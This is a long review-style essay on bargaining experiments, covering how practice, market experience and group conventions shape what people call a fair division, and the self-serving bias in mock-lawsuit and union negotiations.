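Binmore and Swierzbinski also discuss an experiment in which the theory does predict change. Subjects first played eight practice games against a computer that pushed them towards one of two divisions. One gave each player 4, and the other gave player I about 8 and player II about 2. They then played sixteen games against one another. The researchers could make the theory predict either division by changing how quickly each player's money lost value.

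Subjects who had practised the unequal division moved steadily towards equality when theory predicted equality. Subjects who had practised equality moved only slightly, if at all, when theory predicted 8 and 2. Even those who had practised the unequal division, and for whom theory also predicted it, stayed at around 7 and 2.5. Binmore and Swierzbinski's explanation is that some players are slow to give up an outcome they regard as fair, and that a few such people can affect how everyone else should bargain. They write that about a tenth of subjects in their own bargaining experiments seem unmoved by strategic considerations. This is a substantial concession to Güth's side, because if experience alone were at work, it should have been as easy to lead people away from equality as towards it.

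### Equal splits as a response to confusion

In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) found that how hard a game is to understand affects whether experienced players use even splits less, as they should if an even split is a beginner's guess. Groups of three students divided a prize by majority vote, so a proposer needed only one other person's support. The games lasted one, two or three rounds, and the researchers analysed only the behaviour of people who already had experience of the rules.

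Weak positions are surprisingly hard to spot in the longer games. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are dividing a dollar and propose in that order. If all three proposals fail, Ann gets 20 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 40. In theory, Ann can keep the whole dollar with Carol's support, even though Carol seems to be in the strongest position. In the last round, Carol would buy Ann's vote for 20 cents and keep 80. Bob knows this in the second round, so he would also buy Ann's vote for 20 cents, because Carol's would cost him 80. Carol would then get nothing, so she gains nothing by voting down Ann's opening proposal.

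At the California Institute of Technology, proposers who sought the support of one weak partner kept an average of 77 per cent of the prize in one-round games, 69 per cent in two-round games and just over 50 per cent in three-round games. Even splits between the two partners made up 9, 7 and 62 per cent of these offers, respectively. Students at the University of California, Irvine, where average mathematics scores are lower, turned to even splits sooner. In three-round games with a known order of proposers, up to 90 per cent of their offers to a single weak partner were even.

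A general preference for equality cannot explain this pattern, because the same kinds of students made very unequal offers when the game was simple. Voters also responded to a proposal's fairness in the longer games but showed no sign of doing so in the one-round games. Given how people voted, proposers who sought one weak partner's support made offers close to the most profitable ones available. So an even split made sense for a proposer who couldn't tell what others would accept, even one with no interest in fairness.

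These results support one part of Binmore's argument, that people must understand a game before they can exploit it. They count against any suggestion that practice always brings this understanding. If people fall back on equality when confused, a newcomer who calls an even split fair may have no firm view about what anyone deserves.

### Teaching people what to expect

In all these experiments, players gained their experience from the game itself, so it is hard to separate what they learned about the rules from what they learned about one another. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, kept the rules the same and gave people different opponents. Thirty students at the University of Illinois bargained over lottery tickets, as in the Michigan game, but half of them could win $40 and the other half $10.

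Under this arrangement, an equal division could plausibly mean two things. If both players get half the tickets, they have the same chance of winning. If the $40 player gets 20 per cent of the tickets and the $10 player gets 80, each can expect to win $8 on average. In earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly, while players who knew both prizes moved towards equal average winnings.

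Each student played 25 games. In each game, the two players first stated how many tickets they wanted. If the demands were incompatible, each player either repeated the demand or accepted what the other had offered. If both repeated their demands, they got nothing. In two of the three groups, students unknowingly played the first 15 games against a computer. In one of these groups, the computer led players to expect a 20-80 division by holding to its demands against the $40 players and giving way to the $10 players. In the other, it led them to expect 50-50. The third group played against other people throughout. For the last 10 games, everybody played within their own group, and each player could see how the opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

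When players reached agreement in these last ten games, the $40 player's average share was 27.3 per cent in the first group, 49.7 per cent in the second and 43.2 per cent in the group that had never played against the computer. The differences did not shrink significantly as the games went on.

The arithmetic of the second stage shows why. Suppose the $40 player has demanded 50 per cent of the tickets and the $10 player 80 per cent. If the $40 player accepts her offer, he gets 20 per cent for certain. If he insists on his own, he gets 50 per cent if she accepts and nothing if she insists too. He should therefore insist only if 50(1 − q) is greater than 20, where q is the probability that she insists, which means q must be below 0.6. She gets 50 per cent by accepting, and 80 per cent by insisting if he accepts, so she should insist only if she thinks the chance that he will insist is below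 0.375.

In a traditional theory of bargaining, the player who can tolerate less risk of disagreement gives in. In this example that is the $10 player, and the result is 50-50. But if both players have learned that $40 players always give in, the $10 player expects the $40 player to yield, and the $40 player expects the $10 player to insist. Each then does best by doing what the other expects. Their behaviour confirms the expectation, and the next pair has the same reason to follow it.

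The experiment is strong evidence that a group's history can determine how its members divide things. However, the ten members of each group kept meeting one another, so the comparison is effectively between three small groups. Players also saw their opponents' records, which must have strengthened the effect. Roth and Schoumaker did not report what the players considered fair. A $40 player who had learned that insisting on half gets you nothing might accept 20 per cent and still consider it unfair.

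### Market experience and refusals

Refusals are better evidence of such resentment, at least when they cannot affect later offers. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky used refusals to study how earlier dealings in a market affect later bargaining. They ran three experiments in Zurich with 444 subjects, mostly students. In the first, 150 people each spent fifteen rounds in one of two markets. In one market, two proposers competed to make a deal with a single responder, and the average offer was 78 chips out of 100. In the other, two responders competed for a single proposer's offer, and the average was 31.

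Everyone then played fifteen rounds of the ultimatum game without competition. Before seeing the offer, each responder set the lowest number of chips he or she would accept, and the computer rejected anything lower. Proposers never learned this minimum, and partners changed at random every round, so responders could not gain from a reputation for toughness. In the first round, the average minimum was 36 chips among responders from the market with low offers and 49 among those from the market with high offers. The difference averaged about 10 chips over all fifteen rounds and had shrunk by roughly half by the end.

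A chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money would have given the responder 75 chips. At 36 chips the responder gets about 16 per cent of the money, and at 49 about 24 per cent. Experience had a large effect on how much inequality people would accept, but neither group insisted on anything close to an equal split.

Two further experiments examined what kind of experience mattered. In one, proposers and responders swapped roles after the market stage, so a person who had seen low offers might have profited from them as a proposer. In the other, everyone learned the average offers in both markets. Herz and Taubinsky estimated that 50 to 75 per cent of the effect came from the offers people had seen, and the rest from what they had earned themselves. Most of the effect therefore came from learning what was normal in the market around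 them, rather than from getting used to their own income.

It is less certain that their idea of a fair share changed. Herz and Taubinsky's model has a responder subtract something from the value of an offer if it falls short of the share of the money he feels entitled to. Let r be that share and β the weight he gives to each unit of shortfall. If he accepts x chips, he gets x units of money and the proposer gets 3(100 − x), for a total of 300 − 2x. He accepts if

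x − β[r(300 − 2x) − x] ≥ 0,

which makes his lowest acceptable offer

x = 300βr / (1 + β + 2βr).

If both groups give fairness the same weight, with β at 0.67, the observed minimums of 36 and 49 chips imply that one group felt entitled to about 40 per cent of the money and the other to about 60. If both groups instead felt entitled to exactly half, the same minimums imply that β was 0.46 in one group and 0.94 in the other. In the first case the market changed what people thought was fair, and in the second it changed how much they cared about fairness. Herz and Taubinsky acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations. Asking participants what division would be fair might have separated them.

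### From bargaining power to fairness judgements

Binmore's experiments on outside options come closer to fairness judgements. If Ann is bargaining with Bob over $10 and can get $4 elsewhere, economists have two ways of predicting the result. One, called splitting the difference, treats the $4 as her disagreement payoff and shares the other $6 equally, so she gets $7 and Bob gets $3. The other ignores the $4 and predicts $5 each, because Ann would not give up $5 to take $4. If she could get $6 elsewhere, the second method predicts that Bob would offer her exactly $6 to stop her leaving, and he would keep $4. Splitting the difference would give her $8.

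*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared these predictions and found that the second performed well compared with the first. An option that Ann would not take had little influence on the deal, even though she could easily argue that someone with $4 in hand deserves more than someone with nothing.

*Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991) compared two ways talks can break down, which should determine which prediction holds. When breakdown is optional, Ann gets her $4 only if she decides to leave, so the option should not matter. When breakdown is forced, chance may end the talks after any refusal, leaving Ann with $4 and Bob with nothing. Delay is then riskier for Bob than for Ann, and if they are otherwise in the same position, theory predicts that they will split the difference. The $4 should therefore add $2 to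 Ann's share under forced breakdown and nothing under optional breakdown.

When subjects later answered questions about fairness, their answers varied with the game they had played. Binmore and his co-authors, quoted by Zwick and Mak, reported evidence that players who have changed how they bargain will defend the change as fair. In their view, players can replace rules of thumb about fairness with rules that better reflect bargaining power, provided the old ones are not too firmly established, and then call the new rules fair.

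This is direct evidence about judgement, but it has two other possible explanations. People who have just taken $7 of $10 have a motive to call that fair, and they lose nothing by saying so. The two games also had different rules. Someone who had never played might think that Ann deserves more when bad luck could leave Bob with nothing, in which case the rules rather than experience would explain the difference in answers. To rule this out, experimenters would need to ask people who had only read the instructions the same questions, or compare groups that had different experiences under identical rules, as Binmore et al. did at Michigan.

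The evidence that experience changes behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it changes what people call fair. Fifteen games against a computer left the $40 players in Illinois with shares more than 20 percentage points apart, and fifteen rounds in a market raised people's minimum acceptable offer in Zurich by about a third. Both could have happened without anyone changing their mind about what was fair. Players can learn what others will accept much faster than they revise their views of what others deserve, and an experiment that records only offers and refusals may not show the difference.

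## Do players call fair whatever their own group has settled on?

In Binmore's 1991 experiment on outside options, views of fairness varied with people's experience, but the bargaining rules varied too. At Michigan, Binmore and colleagues gave all 21 groups the same rules and varied the practice each group had before playing for real money, so different rules could not explain any disagreement between the groups about fairness.

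### Four kinds of practice

Each student sat at a screened-off computer that showed the possible divisions as a blue region. Player I made a claim by moving a cursor along the bottom axis, and player II by moving one up the side. If the two claims met inside the region, both players got the tickets they had claimed. After every ten games, an on-screen roulette wheel decided whether each student won $10, and the chance of winning depended on the student's tickets from those games. Awarding tickets makes attitudes to risk less important, because a student who wants the $10 should value the fiftieth ticket as much as the first.

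Students knew that they were playing the ten practice games against computer players, which the paper calls robots. Yellow squares on the screen showed what each possible opponent had last claimed. The robots started from the same scattered positions every time and moved slowly towards one of four divisions. Binmore and colleagues steered them towards equal gains in five groups, the Kalai-Smorodinsky division in three, the Nash division in three and the greatest sum in five. Another five groups also practised equal gains, but with less help from the screen. In the forty real games, the squares showed the latest claims of the other members of the group.

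The groups probably started out alike. In the first two practice games, the median claims for player I averaged about six tickets, whichever division the robots were moving towards. By the first two real games, the medians ranged from 4.55 to 5.50 in the groups that had practised equal gains, and from 8.10 to 9.50 in those that had practised the greatest sum.

The students had learned to respond to the robots rather than copy them. Near the end of practice, the robots in the equal-gains groups were claiming about 4.1 tickets in either role. Player I's most profitable claim against them was about 4.6, and the students' medians were closer to 4.6 than to 4.1. So practice gave the students a starting point, but it probably didn't teach them to regard 4.1 tickets each as the proper division.

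### Why equal gains did not last

Moving from equal gains towards the greatest sum always gives player I more tickets than player II loses, and since everyone spent about half the games in each role, everyone would have gained. A student averages 4.1 tickets a game under equal gains and 6 under the greatest sum, which over forty games means expected prizes of $16.40 and $24. Yet the greatest sum was the hardest division to train people to use, and groups that had practised it began moving away from it almost as soon as they played one another, although Binmore and colleagues had thought it might be especially attractive.

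The reason is how the computer treated claims near the edge. It accepted pairs of claims just outside the blue region some of the time. Let r be the distance of a pair of claims from the point at which both players get nothing, and let R be the distance to the edge in the same direction. The probability that the computer accepted a pair just outside was

p = 1 − ((r − R) / 0.1R)²,

which falls from one at the edge to zero at 10 per cent beyond it.

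Suppose Ann is player I, Bob is player II, and each expects the other to claim 4.1 tickets. If Ann claims 4.5 instead, their claims are only 2 per cent outside the region, because the edge is fairly flat there. The computer accepts them 96 per cent of the time, and she averages 4.3 tickets. If Bob claims 4.5 instead, their claims are 8 per cent outside. The computer accepts them 36 per cent of the time, and he averages 1.6. Ann therefore has a reason to claim more, while Bob has a reason to be careful. Her advantage shrinks as her claims rise and his fall, and it disappears around the Nash division. Past that point Bob has the advantage, so groups that start at the greatest sum tend to drift back.

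If players could claim any amount, the only equilibrium with a real chance of agreement would be close to the Nash division. But the students claimed in tenths of a ticket, which created twelve equilibria, ranging from 6.3 and 3.6 tickets to 9.3 and 2.5. The equal-gains and greatest-sum divisions lie outside this range. All 21 groups finished with median claims inside it.

The groups also finished very close to exact equilibria. In the first real games, at least one player could typically have gained half a ticket, worth about five cents, by moving away from the median claim. By the last games, that possible gain was typically about 0.03 tickets, or a third of a cent. The medians had settled by the forty-first game. In several groups, however, some students were still making claims that cost them more than half a ticket.

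Strategic play therefore ruled out two of the starting points but left a wide range of possible conventions, and a group's starting point affected which one it reached. Groups gave up equal gains easily, which is surprising because in a later experiment that Binmore and Swierzbinski describe, people who had practised equality hardly moved when theory predicted an unequal division. The Michigan groups may have moved more readily because their screens made profitable claims unusually easy to find.

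### What the groups called fair

After the last game, the computer displayed the question, "What do you feel would be a fair amount for each player ..." Students answered by moving both players' cursors. The table gives the results for player I. The columns for claims and fair answers show medians, in tickets, and the last two show standard deviations, which measure the spread within each group.

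| Group | Practice | Claim in first real games | Claim in last games | Called fair | Spread of last claims | Spread of fair answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal gains | 4.60 | 6.90 | 7.10 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Equal gains | 5.00 | 6.35 | 5.55 | 0.40 | 1.74 |
| 3 | Equal gains | 4.70 | 7.20 | 6.50 | 0.51 | 1.64 |
| 4 | Equal gains | 4.75 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| 5 | Equal gains | 4.70 | 6.40 | 6.05 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
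| 6 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.95 | 7.20 | 6.90 | 0.26 | 1.59 |
| 7 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 7.10 | 8.15 | 7.85 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 8 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.50 | 7.50 | 7.60 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 9 | Nash | 7.85 | 8.00 | 7.95 | 0.18 | 1.15 |
| 10 | Nash | 7.95 | 8.55 | 8.20 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 11 | Nash | 8.20 | 8.40 | 8.20 | 0.11 | 1.30 |
| 12 | Greatest sum | 9.05 | 8.30 | 7.90 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| 13 | Greatest sum | 9.50 | 8.95 | 8.15 | 0.25 | 2.06 |
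| 14 | Greatest sum | 8.10 | 9.30 | 9.00 | 0.29 | 1.74 |
| 15 | Greatest sum | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.20 | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| 16 | Greatest sum | 9.25 | 8.30 | 8.40 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 17 | Equal gains, less help | 5.50 | 7.45 | 6.40 | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| 18 | Equal gains, less help | 4.90 | 8.15 | 6.00 | 0.19 | 2.52 |
| 19 | Equal gains, less help | 4.95 | 7.25 | 7.00 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| 20 | Equal gains, less help | 4.95 | 6.55 | 6.10 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
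| 21 | Equal gains, less help | 4.55 | 7.00 | 6.70 | 0.47 | 1.30 |

The median fair answer was 7.10 or less in all ten groups that had practised equal gains, and 7.90 or more in all eight that had practised the Nash division or the greatest sum. Students did not choose their robots, so the views they arrived with are unlikely to explain such a consistent difference.

The students weren't simply repeating the division they had practised either. In the equal-gains groups, the robots had ended up claiming about 4.1 tickets as player I, but the students called between 5.55 and 7.10 fair. Groups with the same practice also differed in what they called fair, depending on where they had finished. Among those that had practised the greatest sum, group 14 finished highest and called 9.00 fair, while group 15 finished lowest and called 8.20 fair.

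Binmore and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 21 pairs of medians and got

fair claim = 0.9999 × last claim − 0.40.

So if one group ended a ticket higher than another, the line predicts that its fair answer will be a ticket higher too. The slope has a standard error of 0.14, so values from about 0.7 to 1.3 are plausible. The line accounts for 73 per cent of the variation between groups (an R-squared of 0.73), or 90 per cent without the five groups that had less help.

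No group's median answer about what was fair came close to equal numbers of tickets. Group 2 came nearest, with 5.55 tickets for player I and 3.65 for player II. In the original grapefruit problem, 82 per cent of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's respondents divided the fruit so that the two men, Jones and Smith, benefited equally. The comparison is loose because the Michigan students constantly changed places with each other, which Jones and Smith never did.

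On average, though, students thought that player I should get about 0.4 tickets less than player I had been claiming. The fair median for player I was below the final claim in 17 of the 21 groups, including four of the five that had practised equal gains with a full display. The fair median for player II was above the final claim in only ten groups, whereas a preference for equality left over from before the experiment should have raised player II's share as well as lowering player I's. Some students may have chosen a division safely inside the blue region. A preference for equality is a more plausible explanation for group 18, where players I and II were claiming 8.15 and 3.05 tickets by the end but students called 6.00 and 3.35 fair.

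### Did members of a group agree?

The connection is much weaker for individuals. Binmore and colleagues compared the 252 students' fair answers with their own last claims as player I and found a slope of 0.64, so a two-ticket difference between two students' claims predicts a difference of only about 1.3 tickets between their fair answers. The R-squared was 0.14, which means the claims leave most of the variation in fair answers unexplained.

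Part of the difference is statistical. A median over twelve people evens out their individual differences. One student's last claim is also an imperfect measure of what the whole group was doing, which tends to pull the fitted slope towards zero.

But much of the difference is real disagreement. In every group, the fair answers were more spread out than the last claims, usually several times as much. In group 18, the most extreme case, members had almost converged on a single claim, with a standard deviation of 0.19, while their fair answers had a standard deviation of 2.52. A rough calculation from the medians and standard deviations suggests that about two thirds of the variation in fair answers was between members of the same group.

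The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a group's middle opinion follows its practice, but much weaker evidence that each member's opinion does. A group can keep firmly to a convention even when its members disagree about it. A student in group 18 who thought that player I deserved 5 tickets would still have done badly by claiming only 5 as player I, since player II's claims left room for about 8. The student would also have gained little by claiming more as player II, because the computer would have rejected most larger claims when the opponent claimed 8.

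A later question asked whether people ought to "play fair" in this sort of situation or whether it was socially acceptable to use whatever bargaining power they had. Only 89 of the 252 students, about 35 per cent, said people ought to play fair. Binmore and colleagues think the students saw no contradiction between being fair and pursuing their own advantage, because the outcome the median student called fair was close to the one this pursuit had produced.

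Another possible explanation is that most of the students gave the question about fair amounts little thought because they did not think fairness had much to do with the game. The published figures don't separate the 89 from the rest. Indifference would be a poor explanation if the students who thought people ought to play fair had also named their group's usual division. But if they had named something closer to equal tickets, the result would mostly come from people with little interest in fairness.

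### Did anyone gain by calling the outcome fair?

Students played both roles, so they had no side to defend, but they may still have wanted to think well of their own behavior. A student in group 14 who had claimed more than 9 tickets about twenty times may not have wanted to call that greedy.

The experiment is also a less demanding test of fairness than it looks, because players took turns in both roles, so any division the whole group followed treated everyone about equally over the session. Ignoring the occasional rejected pair, someone who followed the convention averaged about 5.9 tickets a game in the group that settled on 9.30 and 2.50, and 5 in the group that settled on 6.40 and 3.60. A student who judged the session as a whole could call either division fair without changing any principle, and could even prefer the more unequal one because it gave everybody more.

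The students might have been less accommodating if they had been stuck in one role. Somebody who received 2.50 tickets in every game while a stranger received 9.30 would have had a real complaint. Fixing the roles would bring back the problem of self-interest, but only for the players who profited. If those who got the smaller share still came to call the division fair, their judgements would be particularly informative, because they would be judging against their own interests.

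### The cursors and the display

Students answered the question about fairness with the same cursors and the same kind of scale they had used for fifty games. A student with no opinion could easily have put the cursors back where they usually went, which would produce the pattern in the medians without any change in moral views. A question in a different form would have been a stronger test, such as how two strangers should divide a sum of money when one of them can make better use of it.

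Binmore and colleagues don't report what students who had only read the instructions thought was fair, so we can't tell how far each group moved from the view its members would otherwise have held. The claims in the first practice games, about 6 tickets for player I and 3 for player II, are a poor substitute because they show how students began to bargain, not what they thought was fair.

The instructions may also have affected what students called fair. They told students that bargaining to maximise their average number of tickets would give them the best chance of winning, but also asked them not to feel that the researchers expected any particular behaviour. After forty games of trying to maximise tickets, a student might reasonably have read the question about fairness as another question about how to play.

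Critics could also object to the display. In the first 16 groups, a second cursor showed how many tickets a claim would win on average if the other students repeated their latest claims. As the student tried out different claims, a third cursor marked the best one found so far. Binmore and colleagues acknowledge that these cursors may have made adjusting to the others the obvious choice, and so produced the behaviour they were studying.

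They reply that play hardly changed when they removed this indicator for the last five groups. Students in those groups still saw what the others had claimed, but had to work out the best response themselves. They moved away from equal gains as readily as the groups with the indicator, and their final median claims for player I were somewhat higher, averaging 7.28 tickets compared with 6.67.

This reply is convincing about play but less so about fairness. In the five groups without the indicator, there was no clear connection between where a group finished and what it called fair. Group 18 finished highest and gave the lowest fair answer. Groups 17 and 18 also fit the line for all 21 groups worst. Five groups are too few to show that there was no connection. Still, an indicator that marks one claim as best might lead students to think of that claim as right in some broader sense, and the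 results from these five groups don't rule that out.

### Which came first, the practice or the judgement?

Isoni and colleagues cite the Michigan study as evidence that an equilibrium induced by an experimenter can have lasting effects. They add that precedents may be linked to what players think is right. This makes it harder to tell whether people settle on a division and then approve of it, or come to think it fair and then claim accordingly.

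The movement away from equal gains counts against the second account in its simple form. If practice had convinced students that 4.1 tickets each was fair, and fairness had then governed their claims, they would have stayed at that division. But judgement and play might have influenced each other, with a slightly higher claim coming to seem normal, then acceptable, then fair. Binmore and colleagues asked about fairness only once, at the end, so their data cannot show whether judgements or claims changed first.

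They conclude more broadly that it is a major error to suppose that norms are commonly rigid enough to keep people out of equilibrium in the long run. This fits Binmore's evolutionary theory, in which, as Le Pargneux explains it, fairness norms are a device for choosing among stable and efficient equilibria. However, the Michigan students had practised the division they abandoned most readily for only ten games against robots, so their abandoning it is weak evidence about norms that people have followed since childhood.

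### Does playing together create an obligation?

When students called their group's division fair, they may have meant that people ought to follow it or only that people usually did. Philosophers similarly distinguish between plain expectations about what others will do and normative expectations about what they ought to do. The philosopher David Lewis explained conventions mainly through plain expectations. He thought that people also have some duty to conform, but only because of a separate principle against frustrating other people's reasonable expectations.

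In *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, Guala asks whether a convention can become something people ought to follow in its own right. He describes a game in which three players each choose red or blue and earn 10 tokens apiece if all three choose the same colour. Groups soon settle on one colour and stay with it. After nine rounds, the experimenters privately tempt one player to switch. If she sticks to the usual colour, all three get 200 tokens, and if she switches, she gets 300 and the others get nothing. The others don't know about the offer when they choose, but they will find out afterwards what she did. The group will never meet again.

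Only 29 per cent of the tempted players switched. Some of the rest may have been unwilling to hurt anyone, whatever had happened earlier. To measure this, the experimenters gave other players the same choice in a single-round game. Two people had already chosen red, and a third could either choose red too, which gave all three 200 tokens each, or take 300 and leave the other two with nothing. In this game, 68 per cent took the 300. Playing nine rounds together therefore seems to have made people much more willing to give up money to keep to a convention. Guala and Mittone (2010), in *How history and convention create norms*, conclude from their experiments that conventions naturally tend to turn into norms. In the abstract of their working paper, *An Experimental Study of Conventions and Norms*, they write that outside norms of fairness support a convention and that repetition also gives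 it a force of its own.

Guala gives a good reason to doubt that players conformed out of habit. In a version with four rounds of temptation, they were about as likely to conform in the fourth as in the first, although they had had several chances to notice what conforming cost them. Loyalty is harder to rule out. After nine rounds of earning money with the same two people, a player may feel that she owes them something, and might feel this even if the group had never settled on a colour. At Michigan, partners were anonymous and changed after every game, so players had less reason to feel personal loyalty.

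The colour game also differs from the Michigan game in that red and blue paid everyone the same, so nobody had to accept a smaller share to follow the convention. The results make it more plausible that students who called their group's division fair meant something stronger than "usual", but they do not show that people feel obliged to keep to a convention that gives them 2.50 tickets and somebody else 9.30. The experimenters also recorded choices, not reasons, so a player who stuck with red may have thought it right or may only have feared what the others would think of her.

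In Herz and Taubinsky's market experiments, the offers people had seen affected their later refusals more than their own earnings did. The Michigan students' screens showed everyone's latest claims throughout, so it isn't surprising that their median judgements followed the group so closely.

In Zurich, the offers people had seen no longer had a statistically significant influence after about eight rounds of the new game. People may therefore carry a standard from one group into the next and lose it after enough experience in the new one. The Michigan students answered the question about fairness right after their fortieth game together, when any such influence would have been close to its strongest.

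## Do people call fair what favours their own side?

The Michigan students kept switching roles, but most bargainers outside the laboratory represent one side. A union negotiator never bargains for the employer, and if two standards of fairness are available, one will usually mean higher pay for her members.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a demonstration by the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis. Some people were told that they had worked ten hours at a task and somebody else had worked seven, and others were told the reverse. The seven-hour worker had been paid $25. People who had worked ten hours said the ten-hour worker should get $35.24 on average, while people who had worked seven said $30.29.

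Equal pay for the job would mean $25 for both workers, while equal pay per hour would mean $35.71 for the one who worked longer. The ten-hour workers came within 50 cents of the hourly rule, but the seven-hour workers' average was almost exactly halfway between the two rules. They may have disagreed about which rule was right, or many of them may have compromised. Both rules are defensible, and self-serving bias is usually explained as people leaning towards whichever defensible rule favours them.

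### The motorcycle case

The best-known evidence comes from a mock lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), one member of each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after an accident, and the other played the car driver. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew that the other had the same pages. Each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same material. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a dollar.

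The pairs then had half an hour to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in cash. Every five minutes, both players submitted a sealed bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side owed $5,000 in legal fees. If a pair never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 applied and each side owed $25,000 in fees.

In earlier experiments with this case, plaintiffs put the fair settlement roughly $18,000 higher on average than defendants did, and the pairs who disagreed most were the least likely to settle. But a quarrelsome person might both exaggerate a claim and refuse to compromise, so this didn't show that the bias caused the failures to settle. The 1995 experiment therefore varied when people learned their roles. Some knew their side from the start, while others read the testimony, judged what was fair and guessed the award before finding out. About 28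 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned them afterwards.

Quarrelsome people should have been about equally common in both conditions, so they are a poor explanation of the difference. Autor adds that when people learned their roles no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for how far apart the two sides' perceptions were. We would expect this if knowing your side changes how you read the evidence.

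It is still odd that so many pairs failed to settle, because going to the judge was expensive. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of $45,000 and the defendant expects $25,000. After fees, the plaintiff expects to end up with $20,000 and the defendant expects to lose $50,000, so both would prefer an immediate settlement between those figures to a trial. Self-interest alone would rule out an early deal only if their guesses differed by more than $50,000.

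Some players must have held out for other reasons. They may have expected the other side to give in, and settling saves less as the fees add up. Or they may have preferred losing money to accepting a settlement they considered unfair, which people often do, as George Loewenstein explains in Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading the case, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful, because the direction was the same and people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole drop in settlements. That seems generous. The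 original difference of 22 percentage points is probably an overestimate, and it is uncertain how often knowing their roles stops people from settling.

### Bias or excuse?

A plaintiff who calls $50,000 fair may believe it, or may just want a respectable way to ask for more money. Paying people for accurate guesses of the judge's award helps to tell these apart, because a plaintiff who thought the judge had awarded $30,000 would hurt her chance of being paid by writing down $50,000. In *Creating Convergence*, which used the same case and also rewarded accuracy, plaintiffs' guesses were still $21,783 higher on average than defendants' guesses. Most of these people probably misread the case sincerely. However, the reward applied only to guesses about the judge, and questions about fairness have no correct answer to reward.

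Everyone in the 1995 experiment knew which side they were on by the time they negotiated, so everyone could make excuses. If excuses were all that mattered, settlement rates should have been the same whether people learned their roles before or after reading the testimony. This argument is only as strong as the evidence for the difference observed between these groups, which the replication makes less certain.

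*Creating Convergence* also tested a way to remove the bias, on 49 pairs of MBA students. In 23 of the pairs, the students read that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell to $4,676. One of these pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who made no list. In earlier work, the researchers had found that just telling people about the bias did not help, because they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

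A student who already knew the weak points of her case and was hiding them would have had little reason to change her guess after listing them, so this result also suggests that the bias was mostly sincere. But the instructions implied that a less optimistic guess would be wise, and some students may have changed their guesses for that reason.

People can sincerely believe that a division is fair when it favours them. In *Fair Shares* (2000), the economist James Konow explains this by self-deception. He argues that people feel uncomfortable when they take more than they think fair, and that they can relieve the discomfort by taking less or by persuading themselves that they deserve more. In his experiment, people prepared letters for mailing before dividing money. Gächter and Riedl, in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims* (2003), list it among the experiments that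 found a self-serving bias.

In *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (2013), Cristina Bicchieri and Alex Chavez found both sincere bias and deliberate unfairness in the same bargaining game. Proposers who openly made uneven offers believed the offers were fair and expected the recipients to agree, but the recipients considered them unfair. When proposers could make an uneven offer without the recipient knowing, they did so even though they knew it was unfair. Perhaps people convince themselves that an uneven offer is fair mainly when they might have to justify it.

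In *Essays on Behavioural Game Theory*, Birkeland (2011) discusses the philosopher Jon Elster's argument that nobody could use fairness to manipulate others if nobody ever acted on it sincerely. But sincerity doesn't necessarily make bargaining easier. In Birkeland's model, two purely self-interested people always reach agreement, while two people who care strongly about fairness but hold different principles do not.

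### Which school districts are comparable?

Students with a few dollars or part of a grade at stake might be more biased than people who negotiate for a living. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, surveyed teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania about which other districts they considered comparable to their own. The districts that unions listed paid teachers more than those that boards listed. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

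A teachers' union and a school board can agree that teachers should earn what teachers in similar districts earn, but disagree about which districts are similar. The union can point to a richer district next door, and the board can point to a poorer one of the same size, without either saying anything false.

Autor points out that this was not an experiment and that the answers may have been strategic. A union official might well give a researcher the same list he uses at the bargaining table, whatever he privately thinks of it. Years of bad relations between a union and a board, for example, could also easily have produced both the mismatched lists and the strikes.

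A laboratory study avoids some of these problems. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. The more their ideas of a fair outcome favoured themselves, the longer the strikes lasted. The bias also grew when the situation was more complex. This is what we would expect if people choose among the available arguments, since a complex case gives them more to choose from.

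### When the old claims no longer add up

Gächter and Riedl studied a dispute with far less room for interpretation. Ninety first-year students in Vienna worked in pairs, playing department heads in an imaginary firm. Whoever did better in a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to a salary of 1,660 points, and the other earned a claim to 830. For all but one pair, a roll of the dice then cut the firm's budget from 2,490 points to 2,050, too little to pay both claims. The two had 15 minutes to agree on a new division by computer, and neither would get anything if they failed, so the old claims gave nobody any bargaining power.

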